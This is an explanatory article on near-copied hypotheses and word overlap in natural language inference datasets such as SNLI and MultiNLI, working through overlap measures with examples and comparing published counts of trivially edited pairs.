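# Near-Copied Hypotheses and Word Overlap in Natural Language Inference Datasets: What the Checks Measure and What They Show

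## What is natural language inference data, and why would a writer copy the premise?

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding what one short text, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) defines three labels by what a reasonable person would infer from the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise does not give enough information to judge. Some tests merge neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment.

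Researchers use large sets of labelled pairs to train language systems and to test them. The task is appealing as a test because it is narrow. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that a system can succeed at it by working out what the sentences mean, without solving any other hard problem. That argument assumes there is no easier way to find the label. Near-copies are one reason to doubt this. A near-copy is a hypothesis that somebody made from the premise by a trivial edit, such as deleting a few words or changing one.

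*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an ordinary set of pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) as an illustration. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which follows because one woman and two men make three. The neutral one, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a motive that isn't in the premise. The contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", depends more on common sense than on logic, since people who sell things normally take money for them. This looseness is deliberate. Bowman (2016) explains in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* that non-experts labelled the pairs without an annotation manual, and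 that the labels reflect their intuitions about what each sentence means.

### Making SNLI and MultiNLI

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe how they built SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They took nearly all the premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, saw a caption but not the photo and wrote three alternative captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 people took part, averaging roughly 76 prompts each. This procedure yields the three labels in equal numbers, and it means that workers start with a label and write a sentence to fit it.

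The unseen photo had a purpose. Consider the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which differ by a single word. They contradict each other if both report the same sinking, but if there were two boats the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues found no good general policy for such cases. If annotators treat the events as separate, hardly any contradictions remain. If they treat them as one event, then "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court. Asking for captions of one photo mostly settles the question, because both sentences have to describe the same scene. (A side effect is that a caption for some quite different photo also counts as definitely false, however unrelated it is.)

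Photo captions are short and literal, and they contain little about time, belief or possibility. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) to cover a wider range of text. Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 commission. The premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. The writing task was nearly the same as SNLI's. For each line of text, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The 387 writers worked through a different crowdsourcing platform, Hybrid, and used five versions of the prompt, with example sentences specific to each genre.

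Other workers then relabelled about a tenth of SNLI (including all of its development and test sets) and the development and test sets of MultiNLI. Four people labelled each pair, which made five votes with the writer's own label, and any label with at least three votes became the "gold" label. About 2% of the relabelled pairs in each dataset had no such majority. The gold label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of the relabelled SNLI pairs and 5.6% of the MultiNLI ones. Workers could disagree widely even when there was a majority. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* gives the example of "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" paired with "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", which three workers labelled neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

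These votes check whether the label fits the pair, not how the writer came up with the hypothesis, so a lazy hypothesis with the right label passes as easily as an inventive one. A slide presentation of SNLI by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, includes a clear case. The premise is "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages" and the hypothesis is "Two woman are holding packages". Apart from the slip in "woman", the writer only dropped four words. Four of the five votes were for entailment, and the pair went into the corpus with that label.

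### Why reusing the premise is cheap

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed sum per item, so writing faster raises their hourly wage. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) repeated the MultiNLI procedure with new premises. They paid 40 cents for a hypothesis written from a news sentence and 30 cents for one written from Wikipedia, aiming for 15 dollars an hour. At that wage, a worker has a little over a minute and a half to understand a news sentence and think of something to say about it. They paid about half as much for labelling a ready-made pair.

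A writer can produce each of the three sentences quickly by editing the premise. If the caption is "Two dogs are running through a field," cutting the ending leaves "Two dogs are running", which is true of any photo the caption fits. Adding "after a rabbit" to the full caption gives a sentence that might be true, and inserting "not" after "are" gives a false one. None of these edits requires the writer to imagine a new scene. Deletion works so often because most of the words in a caption add a condition, such as a place, a colour or a number, and removing a condition leaves a weaker claim that holds wherever the original does.

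Deleting words from a premise does not always produce a hypothesis that follows from it. One SNLI premise is "A Man is eating food next to a child on a bench", and its hypothesis is "Man eating child". All three words of the hypothesis occur in the premise in the same order, but the label is contradiction. Deleting "food next to a" makes the child the object of "eating". Whether a deletion preserves truth depends on the role of the deleted words in the sentence, which a count of shared words does not measure.

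Writers took these routes, but not equally often. Bowman tagged 100 random SNLI test pairs by hand. He wrote that an especially popular strategy for neutral sentences was to reuse most of the premise and add a prepositional phrase, an adjective or an adverb. He found nine such insertions, eight of them in neutral pairs, but only one case of copying the premise and negating it, which he called extremely easy to detect. A sample of 100 gives only rough proportions, but it suggests that writers added words to the premise more often than they simply negated it. Strict near-copies make up only a few percent of SNLI, and looser borrowing is more common. When Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues collected new data with a similar procedure, their annotators often reused words or phrases from the premise while rearranging them, changing their endings or substituting synonyms and antonyms.

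It is harder to establish whether the writers were really saving effort, because researchers have only the finished sentences to go on. Gururangan and colleagues offer speed only as a possible explanation. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues tried a version of their task in which each text box already held an editable copy of the premise. They expected this to speed up the work, but annotators took three to four minutes per prompt with or without the copy. So if a near-copy saves effort, the saving is probably not in typing. It may be in not having to think of fresh content. However, the experiment used 19 professional annotators who received regular feedback, and an anonymous crowd may behave differently.

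The organisers knew that workers might be tempted to take shortcuts. The SNLI question page warned against using the same sentence for many prompts, and according to the slides it was revised about ten times "to discourage overly regular data". The Bowman Group at New York University gave more specific instructions in *writing sentences*, the corresponding page for the study by Vania and colleagues. Workers may not copy the source sentence as their "definitely correct" answer and are asked not to stick to a single recipe. They may use synonyms or repeat words, and ideally do some of both. An answer made only by deleting words from the source sentence falls between forbidden copying and permitted repetition, and nothing on the page rules it out. The page also states that no one will lose pay over writing style as long as the attempt is reasonable.

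### What the instructions put into writers' heads

The SNLI instructions used the caption about the two dogs as their example for all three labels. The definitely true caption was "There are animals outdoors." The one that might be true was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," and the definitely false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Gururangan and colleagues found traces of this example throughout the corpus. They ranked words by how strongly they were associated with each label, and "outdoors" and "animal" were both in the top five for entailment. Neutral hypotheses often added a clause of purpose or cause, as in the example, where the puppies run "to catch a stick". The researchers concluded that the example had "likely primed the annotators" to turn dogs into animals and fields into the outdoors. This is plausible, but it can't be proved from SNLI alone, because Flickr30k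 has many dogs and outdoor scenes, and a writer looking for a safe generalisation might have chosen the same words without the example.

Comparing instructions with and without examples gives better evidence. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language datasets, mostly for question answering and none for NLI. For each, they identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples, such as questions beginning "How long". On average, the pattern covered about 73% of the instruction examples and about 61% of the items workers then wrote. For two of the datasets, they also looked at items collected without examples, where the pattern was substantially less common. This is close to a direct demonstration of priming, though for a different kind of writing task from NLI.

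In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions, including the example about dogs, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B instead of crowd workers. Of the hypotheses containing "outdoors", between 87% and 97% were written as entailments, depending on the model. Of the hypotheses beginning with "There", 99% of Mistral's and 86% of GPT-4's were written as entailments. "Outdoors" could again reflect the subject of the photos, but "There" has nothing to do with dogs or fields, and it is the first word of the instructions' example of a true caption. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models copied features of the example, as language models often do. However, they tried only one prompt, which repeated the example sentences to demonstrate the output format, so the example may have influenced the models more than it did the crowd workers.

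This kind of priming does not explain near-copies. The example "There are animals outdoors" shares only the word "are" with the caption about the dogs. A worker who followed the example closely would have replaced the premise's words with more general ones, so workers who only cut a few words must have had some other reason.

### Annotation artifacts, with and without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues introduced the term "annotation artifact" for patterns in workers' writing that result from how the task is framed. Artifacts matter for testing when they correlate with the label. A spelling mistake that is equally common under all three labels doesn't help predict the label. The problem is in the distribution, where certain ways of writing an entailment or a contradiction are so common that they signal the label. An artifact doesn't make any individual pair wrong, since a dog is an animal,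 and two women who embrace while holding packages are holding packages.

Some of these signals are visible in the hypothesis alone. "Nobody" points to contradiction, "outdoors" to entailment, and in SNLI a very short hypothesis is more likely to be an entailment than a long one. To find such clues, researchers train a hypothesis-only classifier, which predicts the label from the hypothesis without the premise. The one that Gururangan and colleagues trained labeled about two thirds of SNLI correctly.

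Other signals appear only when the hypothesis is compared with its premise. Nothing in "Two women are holding packages" hints at a label, but every word in it also appears in its premise. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this, so a dataset could pass that test and still be full of near-copies. Word overlap is the simplest signal of this kind. In the news pairs that Vania and colleagues collected with the MultiNLI procedure, words common to both sentences made up on average 23.5% of the distinct words in an entailment pair, compared with about 18% in both neutral and contradiction pairs. Some difference is to be expected, since a sentence that follows from another is usually about the same things.

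Deleting words from the premise can leave both kinds of trace. It raises the proportion of the hypothesis that comes from the premise, and it makes the hypothesis shorter, which anyone can see without the premise. After finding that 60% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses had seven words or fewer, Gururangan and colleagues began to suspect that writers were deleting words.

The test pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI come from the same writing procedure as the training pairs, so a shortcut that a model learns in training will usually work on the test too. A program that only counts shared words would label the pair about the packages correctly, and so would a program that understood it. A test score is therefore evidence of inference only to the extent that shortcuts can't produce the right labels. But a clue can be present in the data without a given model using it, and a model that does use it may be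 able to label pairs correctly without it.

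## How are near-copies and word overlap measured?

Researchers look for copying by comparing the finished premise and hypothesis. Some checks give a yes or no answer about a particular edit, such as whether a writer could have produced the hypothesis just by deleting words from the premise. Others give a score, normally between 0 and 1, for how much wording the two sentences share. All are simple enough to work through by hand.

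Take the premise "The old man near the judge sold two boats" and four possible hypotheses:

- (a) "The man sold two boats"
- (b) "The judge sold two boats"
- (c) "The old man near the judge sold no boats"
- (d) "The judge near the old man sold two boats"

Only (a) follows from the premise. In (b) and (d) the judge is the seller, which the premise gives no reason to believe, and (c) contradicts the premise. If we ignore capital letters and full stops for now, the premise has nine words, eight of them different, because "the" occurs twice.

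### Tests for a particular edit

A hypothesis is deletion-only if it is a subsequence of the premise, meaning that all its words occur there in the same order, with gaps allowed. The test takes the hypothesis words from left to right and searches for each one in the premise, starting after the previous match. The five words of (a) match at positions 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and those of (b) match at positions 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so both pass. The search fails for (c) at "no", and for (d) at "near", because the only "near" in the premise comes before "judge".

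Some papers use "subsequence" more narrowly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced the HANS test set, uses it to mean an unbroken stretch of the premise. By that definition, (b) is a subsequence because it is the last five words of the premise, but (a) is not, because its writer cut words from the middle. One of the paper's examples, with the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced", has the same construction as (b).

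The test for a one-word edit relies on word-level edit distance, the smallest number of words that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. A program finds it by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the distance between the first few words of the premise and the first few words of the hypothesis, and the program works it out from three neighbouring cells:

- the cell above plus 1, for a deletion;
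- the cell to the left plus 1, for an insertion;
- the diagonal cell, plus 1 if the two current words differ.

The smallest of the three goes into the cell, and the last cell of the grid gives the answer. For (c) the answer is 1, because "no" replaces "two". (Deleting one word also gives a distance of 1, but such a pair already counts as deletion-only.)

Edit distance counts moving a word as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so moves need a separate check. A hypothesis is one move away from its premise if both contain the same words the same number of times and removing one word from each can make them identical. Hypothesis (d) has the same words as its premise but is three moves away.

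The distances for (a), (b) and (d) are all 4. A large edit distance doesn't mean that the writer did much work. For example, deleting 17 words from a 22-word premise gives a distance of 17, but the writer doesn't have to think of any new words.

### Scores for shared words

Containment is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, write it as |h ∩ p| / |h|, where h stands for the words of the hypothesis and p for those of the premise. Three of the examples score 1, and (c) scores 8/9 because only "no" is missing from the premise. The new-token rate is 1 minus containment. Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021), in *IndoNLI*, report this rate for an Indonesian dataset as a rough measure of how varied the writers' wording is.

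Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, divide the number of distinct shared words by the number of distinct words in the shorter text, rather than always using the hypothesis. The hypothesis is usually shorter, so this usually makes little difference, but it matters when a writer has added to the premise. "The old man near the judge sold two boats yesterday" has a containment of 9/10 but scores 1 on their formula, because the premise is now the shorter text and all of its words appear in the hypothesis.

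Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that occur in both sentences divided by the number that occur in at least one of them, or |h ∩ p| / |h ∪ p|. Unlike containment, it falls when the writer leaves words out. Hypothesis (a) shares five of the eight distinct words in the pair with the premise, so its score is 5/8. The score for (c) is 7/9, since "two" and "no" each occur in only one sentence. Vania and colleagues report this measure as "word type overlap".

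Unlike these scores, the longest common subsequence (LCS) depends on word order. It is the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, again with gaps allowed, and a program can find it with a grid much like the one for edit distance. For (d) it is "the old man sold two boats", six words out of nine. A hypothesis is deletion-only exactly when the LCS is the whole hypothesis and the premise has words left over. Mahendra and colleagues use LCS for ordered overlap and Jaccard for unordered overlap. Their LCS scores are percentages, and the entailments in the student-written test set score 71.4. The divisor must be the length of the hypothesis, because hypotheses in that set average 7.7 words and premises 20.4, so a hypothesis of average length can't match 71% of a premise of average length.

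Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) measure overlap in the Basque dataset *XNLIeu* as the cosine similarity of TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) vectors. Each sentence becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in the sentence multiplied by a weight that is higher for words found in few sentences in the collection. The cosine is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

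The weights depend on the collection, so for simplicity this example uses a weight of 1 for every word. The premise vector then has a 2 for "the" and a 1 for each of seven other words, so its length is √11. The length of (a) is √5 and the products add up to 6, so the cosine is 6/√55, or about 0.81.

| | (a) The man sold… | (b) The judge sold… | (c) …sold no boats | (d) The judge near the old man… |
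|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premise? | yes | no | no | no |
| Deletion-only | yes | yes | no | no |
| One-word edit | no | no | yes | no |
| Edit distance | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Containment | 1 | 1 | 8/9 | 1 |
| New-token rate | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap | 5/8 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 1 |
| LCS ÷ hypothesis length | 1 | 1 | 8/9 | 6/9 |
| Cosine, equal weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1 |

The only hypothesis that follows from the premise ties for the lowest Jaccard score, and the contradiction scores higher. Hypothesis (d) has the same containment, Jaccard and cosine scores as an exact copy of the premise would. Only its edit distance and LCS, which depend on order, differ from those of a copy.

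Only the first row separates (a) from (b). The difference between them is grammatical, since "man" is the subject of "sold", while "judge" is part of a phrase that says where the man was. Realistic TF-IDF weights would also separate the two, but in an unhelpful direction. "Judge" is rarer than "man" in most text, so (b) would share the more heavily weighted word with the premise and get the higher cosine.

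A measure that is sensitive to word order can still miss differences in meaning, as two pairs from McCoy and colleagues show. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Both pairs have a containment of 1 and an LCS of three of the hypothesis's five words ("the advised the" and "the visited the").

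The choice of measure can also change which label appears to have more overlap. In the expert-written test set of IndoNLI, entailments score slightly higher than contradictions on Jaccard (21.1 vs. 20.8) but lower on LCS (60.0 vs. 62.5).

### What counts as a word

Before a program can compare two texts, it has to split them into words, a step called tokenisation, and match the words that count as the same. How it does this can change a score as much as the choice of formula does.

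A program that splits text only at spaces treats "boats." and "boats" as different words. If the premise ends in a full stop and hypothesis (a) doesn't, the hypothesis fails the deletion test, its containment drops from 1 to 4/5, and its Jaccard overlap drops from 5/8 to 4/9. Similarly, a program that distinguishes "The" from "the" won't recognize "The old man sold two boats" as a deletion from "Yesterday the old man sold two boats".

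Some researchers leave out stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", because almost any two English sentences share a few. This is reasonable for comparing topics but risky for inference, because many standard stopword lists include "no" and "not". If a program drops "the" and "no" from the boat example, (c) becomes "old man near judge sold boats". All six words appear in the premise in the same order, so the pair counts as deletion-only with a containment of 1, even though (c) contradicts the premise.

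Lemmas are the dictionary forms of words, such as "boat" for "boats" and "sell" for "sold". Comparing lemmas catches copies that exact matching misses. In the SNLI pair about two women holding packages, the writer mistakenly wrote "Two woman", so an exact test for deletion fails but one that compares lemmas succeeds. Lemmas matter more in languages that put a lot of information into word endings. For example, Heredia and colleagues list "Bilboko", Basque for "from Bilbao", as a frequent word, and it doesn't exactly match the plain name "Bilbo". But comparing lemmas also removes differences of tense and number, and the label sometimes depends on them. Bandel and colleagues compared lemmas for a reading comprehension test, where they also left out function words and proper names, but their general definition uses whole words.

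Overlap also depends on whether one counts every occurrence of a word (tokens) or each distinct word once (types). The containment of (c) is similar either way, at 8/9 in tokens and 7/8 in types. But counting only types can miss an edit entirely. "The old man near the old judge sold two boats" adds a claim about the judge's age, yet it has the same set of words as the premise, so its Jaccard overlap is 1.

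Rajaee and colleagues' examples show how easily counting tokens and counting types get mixed up. They give one hypothesis a containment of 11/12, which counts "in" twice in both the numerator and the denominator. Another gets 1/14, although "a" occurs in it twice and also occurs in the premise, so counting tokens gives 2/14 and counting types gives 1/13. They also list the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug" as having full overlap. The writer replaced "lady" with "man", but "man" already occurs elsewhere in the premise, so no word of the hypothesis is new. If each premise word could match only once, the containment would be 9/10. Most of these discrepancies are tiny, but they determine which pairs count as having full overlap, and researchers often treat those pairs separately.

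### What does "overlap above 37%" mean?

Williams and colleagues checked MultiNLI for trivially edited hypotheses, and one of their categories is "token overlap" above 37%. They give no formula, so the threshold is hard to interpret. It would be fairly demanding for Jaccard overlap but very low for containment, where an eight-word hypothesis would exceed it by sharing only "the", "is" and "in" with its premise.

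The released code suggests that the paper very probably measures word overlap as Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in both sentences together. The dataset's web page, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus* by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, points readers to a script that reproduces the categories of the paper's error analysis. The script is part of New York University's *Baseline Models for MultiNLI Corpus* (2018) and bears Adina Williams's name. It calculates Jaccard overlap and sorts the pairs into five bands with boundaries at 0.12, 0.23, 0.37 and 0.6. The 0.37 boundary matches the paper's 37%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Some uncertainty remains because the band that starts at 0.37 ends at 0.6, where a separate "xhigh" band begins, so a total for everything above 37% has to combine the two.

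The tokens also include more than words. The script reads each sentence from a file in which a parser has marked the grammatical structure with brackets, and splits it at spaces. Brackets and full stops therefore count as tokens, and "The" and "the" count as different tokens. This raises most scores. For example, two sentences of eight different words each, with no word in common, still share an opening bracket, a closing bracket and a full stop, so they score 3/19, or 0.16, which is too high for the lowest band.

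The same details can move a near-copy from one band to another. If both sentences end in a full stop, hypothesis (a) scores 8/12, which is in the top band. If the worker left the full stop off the hypothesis, the score drops to 7/12, which is in the band below.

The script's tests for near-copies are looser than their names suggest. The tag "token-del-only" requires only that every distinct token of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in any order. If the premise and hypothesis have the same set of tokens, the script tags the pair as an insertion instead, because it checks for insertions first. Hypothesis (d) would count as an insertion, although its writer inserted nothing. The tag "token-single-sub-or-move" requires the premise and hypothesis each to have exactly one distinct token that the other lacks. Hypothesis (c) meets this requirement, but moving a word without changing it produces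 no such token, so the tag misses the simplest moves.

The script also misses some near-copies. The telephone transcripts in MultiNLI have few capitals or full stops, and one premise that Williams and colleagues print ends with the words "it was really funny". If a worker had copied that ending as "It was really funny.", the script would have treated "It" and the full stop as new tokens and would not have counted the pair as a deletion. The script's counts are best read as approximations to the share of near-copies, and nobody has measured the errors in either direction.

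A second threshold, from much the same team, appears to use a different formula. In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, which describes a competition based on MultiNLI, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) tagged pairs whose sentences "share more than 70% of their tokens". Their example pairs the premise "Let's look for paua shells!" with the hypothesis "Let's look for sticks." Three of the four hypothesis words are in the premise, so the containment is 75%, which is above the threshold, but the Jaccard overlap is only 3/6, or 50%. If punctuation counted, the containment would also fall below 70%. The organisers may not have calculated the overlap exactly, since they assigned tags by hand except where a keyword search was enough. Either way, the 70% threshold is not directly comparable with the 37% in the MultiNLI paper.

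### Why long premises change the ranking

Containment and Jaccard overlap have a fixed relationship once the lengths are known. Let c be the containment and r the number of distinct words in the premise divided by the number in the hypothesis, counting distinct words throughout. Then

Jaccard overlap = c / (r + 1 − c).

If every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, c is 1 and the Jaccard overlap is 1/r. A hypothesis made by deleting words from a premise four times its length can therefore have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.25, even though its containment is 1.

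The two measures can rank pairs differently. One travel-guide premise in MultiNLI has 28 distinct words about a place with a long and troubled history, and its hypothesis is "It has been around for more than 26 centuries." Seven of the nine hypothesis words are in the premise, so containment is 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.75 for the pair about paua shells. Jaccard overlap reverses the order, with 7/30, or 0.23, for the travel guide and 0.5 for the shells. Containment measures how much of the hypothesis the writer could have borrowed, while Jaccard overlap also reflects how many premise words are missing from the hypothesis, which in MultiNLI depends heavily on the genre.

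Data from Bowman and colleagues show the same effect on a larger scale. Professional annotators wrote hypotheses for single sentences from Wikipedia, which averaged 23.3 tokens, and for whole paragraphs, which averaged 66.7. The entailed hypotheses averaged 10.6 tokens for the sentences and 13.0 for the paragraphs, and in both cases about 2.3 of those tokens did not occur in the premise. About 22% of the tokens were therefore new for sentences and 18% for paragraphs, so containment was slightly higher with the longer premises. But Jaccard overlap, estimated roughly from the same averages and ignoring repeated words, falls by half, from about 0.32 to 0.16.

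Long premises inflate containment. A paragraph is likely to contain "the", "was", "in" and the name of its subject, so a hypothesis on the same topic can match these words without copying. High containment is therefore much better evidence of borrowing when the premise is a short caption than when it is a paragraph. The deletion test is harder to pass by chance because the words must also be in the right order, but a short hypothesis made of common words can still pass if the premise is long enough.

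The effect of an edit on Jaccard overlap also depends on sentence length. If a worker replaces one word in a sentence of n different words with a new one, the overlap is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for a five-word sentence and 0.90 for a twenty-word sentence.

With a fixed cut-off such as 37%, these effects matter most when comparing datasets whose premises differ in length. If no word is repeated in the premise, a five-word hypothesis made only by deleting words from it has a Jaccard overlap of 0.36 with a premise of average SNLI length (14 words) and 0.23 with one of average MultiNLI length (22 words). In the New York University script, the brackets and full stops raise these scores to 0.47 and 0.32. The SNLI pair then counts as high overlap and the MultiNLI pair does not, although both hypotheses were made in the same way.

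## How common are near-copies in the main datasets?

Williams and colleagues checked how many hypotheses workers could have made by trivial editing, and compared MultiNLI with SNLI on three counts.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion-only hypotheses | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| One-word edits (adding, replacing or moving a word) | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Pairs with token overlap above 37% | 29% | 30% |

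Strict near-copies are rare in both datasets. Deletions and one-word edits together make up at most 4.1% of SNLI and 2.1% of MultiNLI. Pairs above the overlap threshold are far more common, so most of the shared wording must come from looser borrowing or from two sentences having the same subject.

A pair with only two small edits can fall outside both of the stricter categories, deletion-only and one-word edit. One MultiNLI premise is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11", and its hypothesis is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." The writer dropped the time and replaced "received" with "got". Ten of the eleven hypothesis words come from the premise, but the pair fits neither category. The first two rows of the table therefore give a lower limit on how common light editing is.

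Williams and colleagues' figure of 0.9% for deletion-only hypotheses probably describes the development set, although the paper does not name the set. They count 170 such hypotheses, which implies a base of about 19,000 pairs, or between 17,900 and 20,000 allowing for rounding. In the whole corpus of 433,000 pairs, 0.9% would be about 3,900. The development set has 20,000 pairs, about 19,640 of them with a gold label. The test set is the same size and fits equally well, but researchers usually leave test data alone when they explore a corpus.

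### Do the figures show comparable quality?

Williams and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI's annotations are "comparable in quality" to SNLI's. The figures support a narrow version of this claim. MultiNLI has fewer deletions and one-word edits, so its workers did not take this shortcut more often than SNLI's. But the comparison can only show that MultiNLI is no worse than SNLI, and SNLI is not a standard of careful writing. The relabelling is better evidence of the labels' accuracy. Individual votes matched the gold label 89.0% of the time in SNLI and 88.7% in MultiNLI.

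MultiNLI's workers may have made fewer deletions because writing a new sentence was easier, not necessarily because they were more diligent. A photo caption usually still makes sense without a colour or a place, but cutting a 24-word sentence from a government report down to something grammatical takes more reading.

The overlap figures are the hardest to interpret. A fixed overlap threshold is harder to reach when the premise is long, and MultiNLI's premises are more than 50% longer than SNLI's. Yet about the same share of pairs reaches it in both datasets, which could mean either that MultiNLI's writers borrowed more of the premises' wording than SNLI's did or that they wrote longer hypotheses.

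### Hypotheses made only of the premise's words

None of these figures is broken down by label, but Gururangan and colleagues reported a breakdown for SNLI. They treated each sentence as a bag of words, ignoring word order, and counted the hypotheses fully contained in their premises. These made up 8.8% of entailments and 0.2% of neutral and contradictory hypotheses. If those rates hold in the training set, it has about 16,000 fully contained entailments and only about 700 fully contained hypotheses with another label. An example with another label is "Man eating child", a contradiction made from the words of a premise about a man eating next to a child.

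The result gives some support to Gururangan and colleagues' suspicion that workers deleted words, but deletion does little to explain why SNLI's entailments tend to be short. Even if every fully contained entailment were among the 60% with seven tokens or fewer, they would make up only about 15% of that group. The rest must be short for other reasons, perhaps because a general statement such as "There are animals outdoors" needs few words.

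For MultiNLI, Gururangan and colleagues mention only "similar trends". McCoy and colleagues published actual counts for its 392,702 training pairs. They found 2,158 entailments whose words all occur in the premise, and 261 such hypotheses with another label. They also counted two narrower groups:

- Hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise: 1,274 entailments and 72 others.
- Hypotheses that are a constituent of the premise, meaning a complete unit in its grammatical structure, such as a whole clause: 1,004 entailments and 58 others.

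Each count includes the narrower ones. Subtracting them gives groups that do not overlap.

| Where the hypothesis comes from | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| A constituent of the premise | 1,004 | 58 |
| An unbroken stretch that is not a constituent | 270 | 14 |
| Premise words with gaps or in a new order | 884 | 189 |
| All full-overlap pairs | 2,158 | 261 |

Full overlap is much rarer in MultiNLI than in SNLI, though in both datasets it is more common among entailments than among other pairs. It occurs in about 1.6% of MultiNLI's entailments and 0.1% of its other pairs, assuming that the three labels are equally common.

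In 133 of the 261 exceptions, just over half, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when a worker turned "I don't care" into "I care". Deleting a negation is as quick as deleting an adjective, and it produces a contradiction instead of an entailment.

The other exceptions are more varied. In one, the writer swapped the two nouns in "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" to get "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Another premise mentions a newspaper column "arguing that liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure", and the hypothesis states the failure as a fact. In a third, Enron's executives "were free to exercise their stock options", which the writer shortened to "Top Enron executives were free to exercise".

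The Enron hypothesis belongs to the smallest group in the table. It is an unbroken stretch of the premise that stops in the middle of a phrase, which changes the meaning of "exercise". There are only 14 such pairs, about one in 28,000. McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, had conjectured that untrained annotators who need a false sentence are very unlikely to produce one in this way. One of their examples is "Alice believes Mary is lying", which contains "Alice believes Mary" but does not entail it. Their conjecture seems right, since a worker who wants a contradiction starts from something false to say and would have to look deliberately for a stretch of the premise that happens to form a sentence the premise does not entail.

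McCoy and colleagues extend the conjecture to crowdsourced NLI data in general because MultiNLI has few exceptions even though its text comes from several genres. The 0.2% figure for SNLI is consistent with this, but the two datasets were built using nearly the same writing task, so they are not independent tests.

### Do the counts agree with one another?

The SNLI figures are consistent with each other. Each label accounts for a third of the pairs, so rates of 8.8%, 0.2% and 0.2% average about 3.1% across the dataset. Every deletion-only hypothesis is fully contained in its premise, so the deletion rate should be no higher than 3.1%, and Williams and colleagues' figure is 2.5%.

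The remaining 0.6 points could come from the case-sensitive matching in the New York University script that very probably produced the 2.5%, or from the script's rule of tagging pairs with identical sets of tokens as insertions. Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in a new order are a doubtful explanation, because the script also ignores word order when it looks for deletions.

The MultiNLI figures are inconsistent. McCoy and colleagues' 2,158 and 261 pairs add up to 2,419, or 0.6% of the training data. Full overlap includes every deletion, so this rate should be at least as high as the rate for deletions alone, which Williams and colleagues put at 0.9%. A strict deletion test, which requires the original word order, would widen the gap. It would accept the 1,346 pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise (apart from any exact copies) and an unknown share of the 1,073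 pairs with gaps or a new order, so its rate on the training data would lie between about 0.3% and 0.6%.

The counts may differ because the two teams used different parts of the corpus. If Williams and colleagues used the development set, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A random sample of 20,000 training pairs would contain about 123 with full overlap, and that number would rarely vary by more than about 25. The published count is 170 for deletions alone.

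Only half of the development set, though, comes from the five genres in the training set. The other half comes from five new genres, including letters and the 9/11 report. If the training genres have the same 0.6% rate here as in the training set, they contribute about 62 pairs, and the remaining 108 must come from the 10,000 pairs in the new genres. The new genres would then have a rate of about 1.1%, nearly twice as high. This is possible, but their premises are about as long as those in the training genres, and nobody has reported such a difference.

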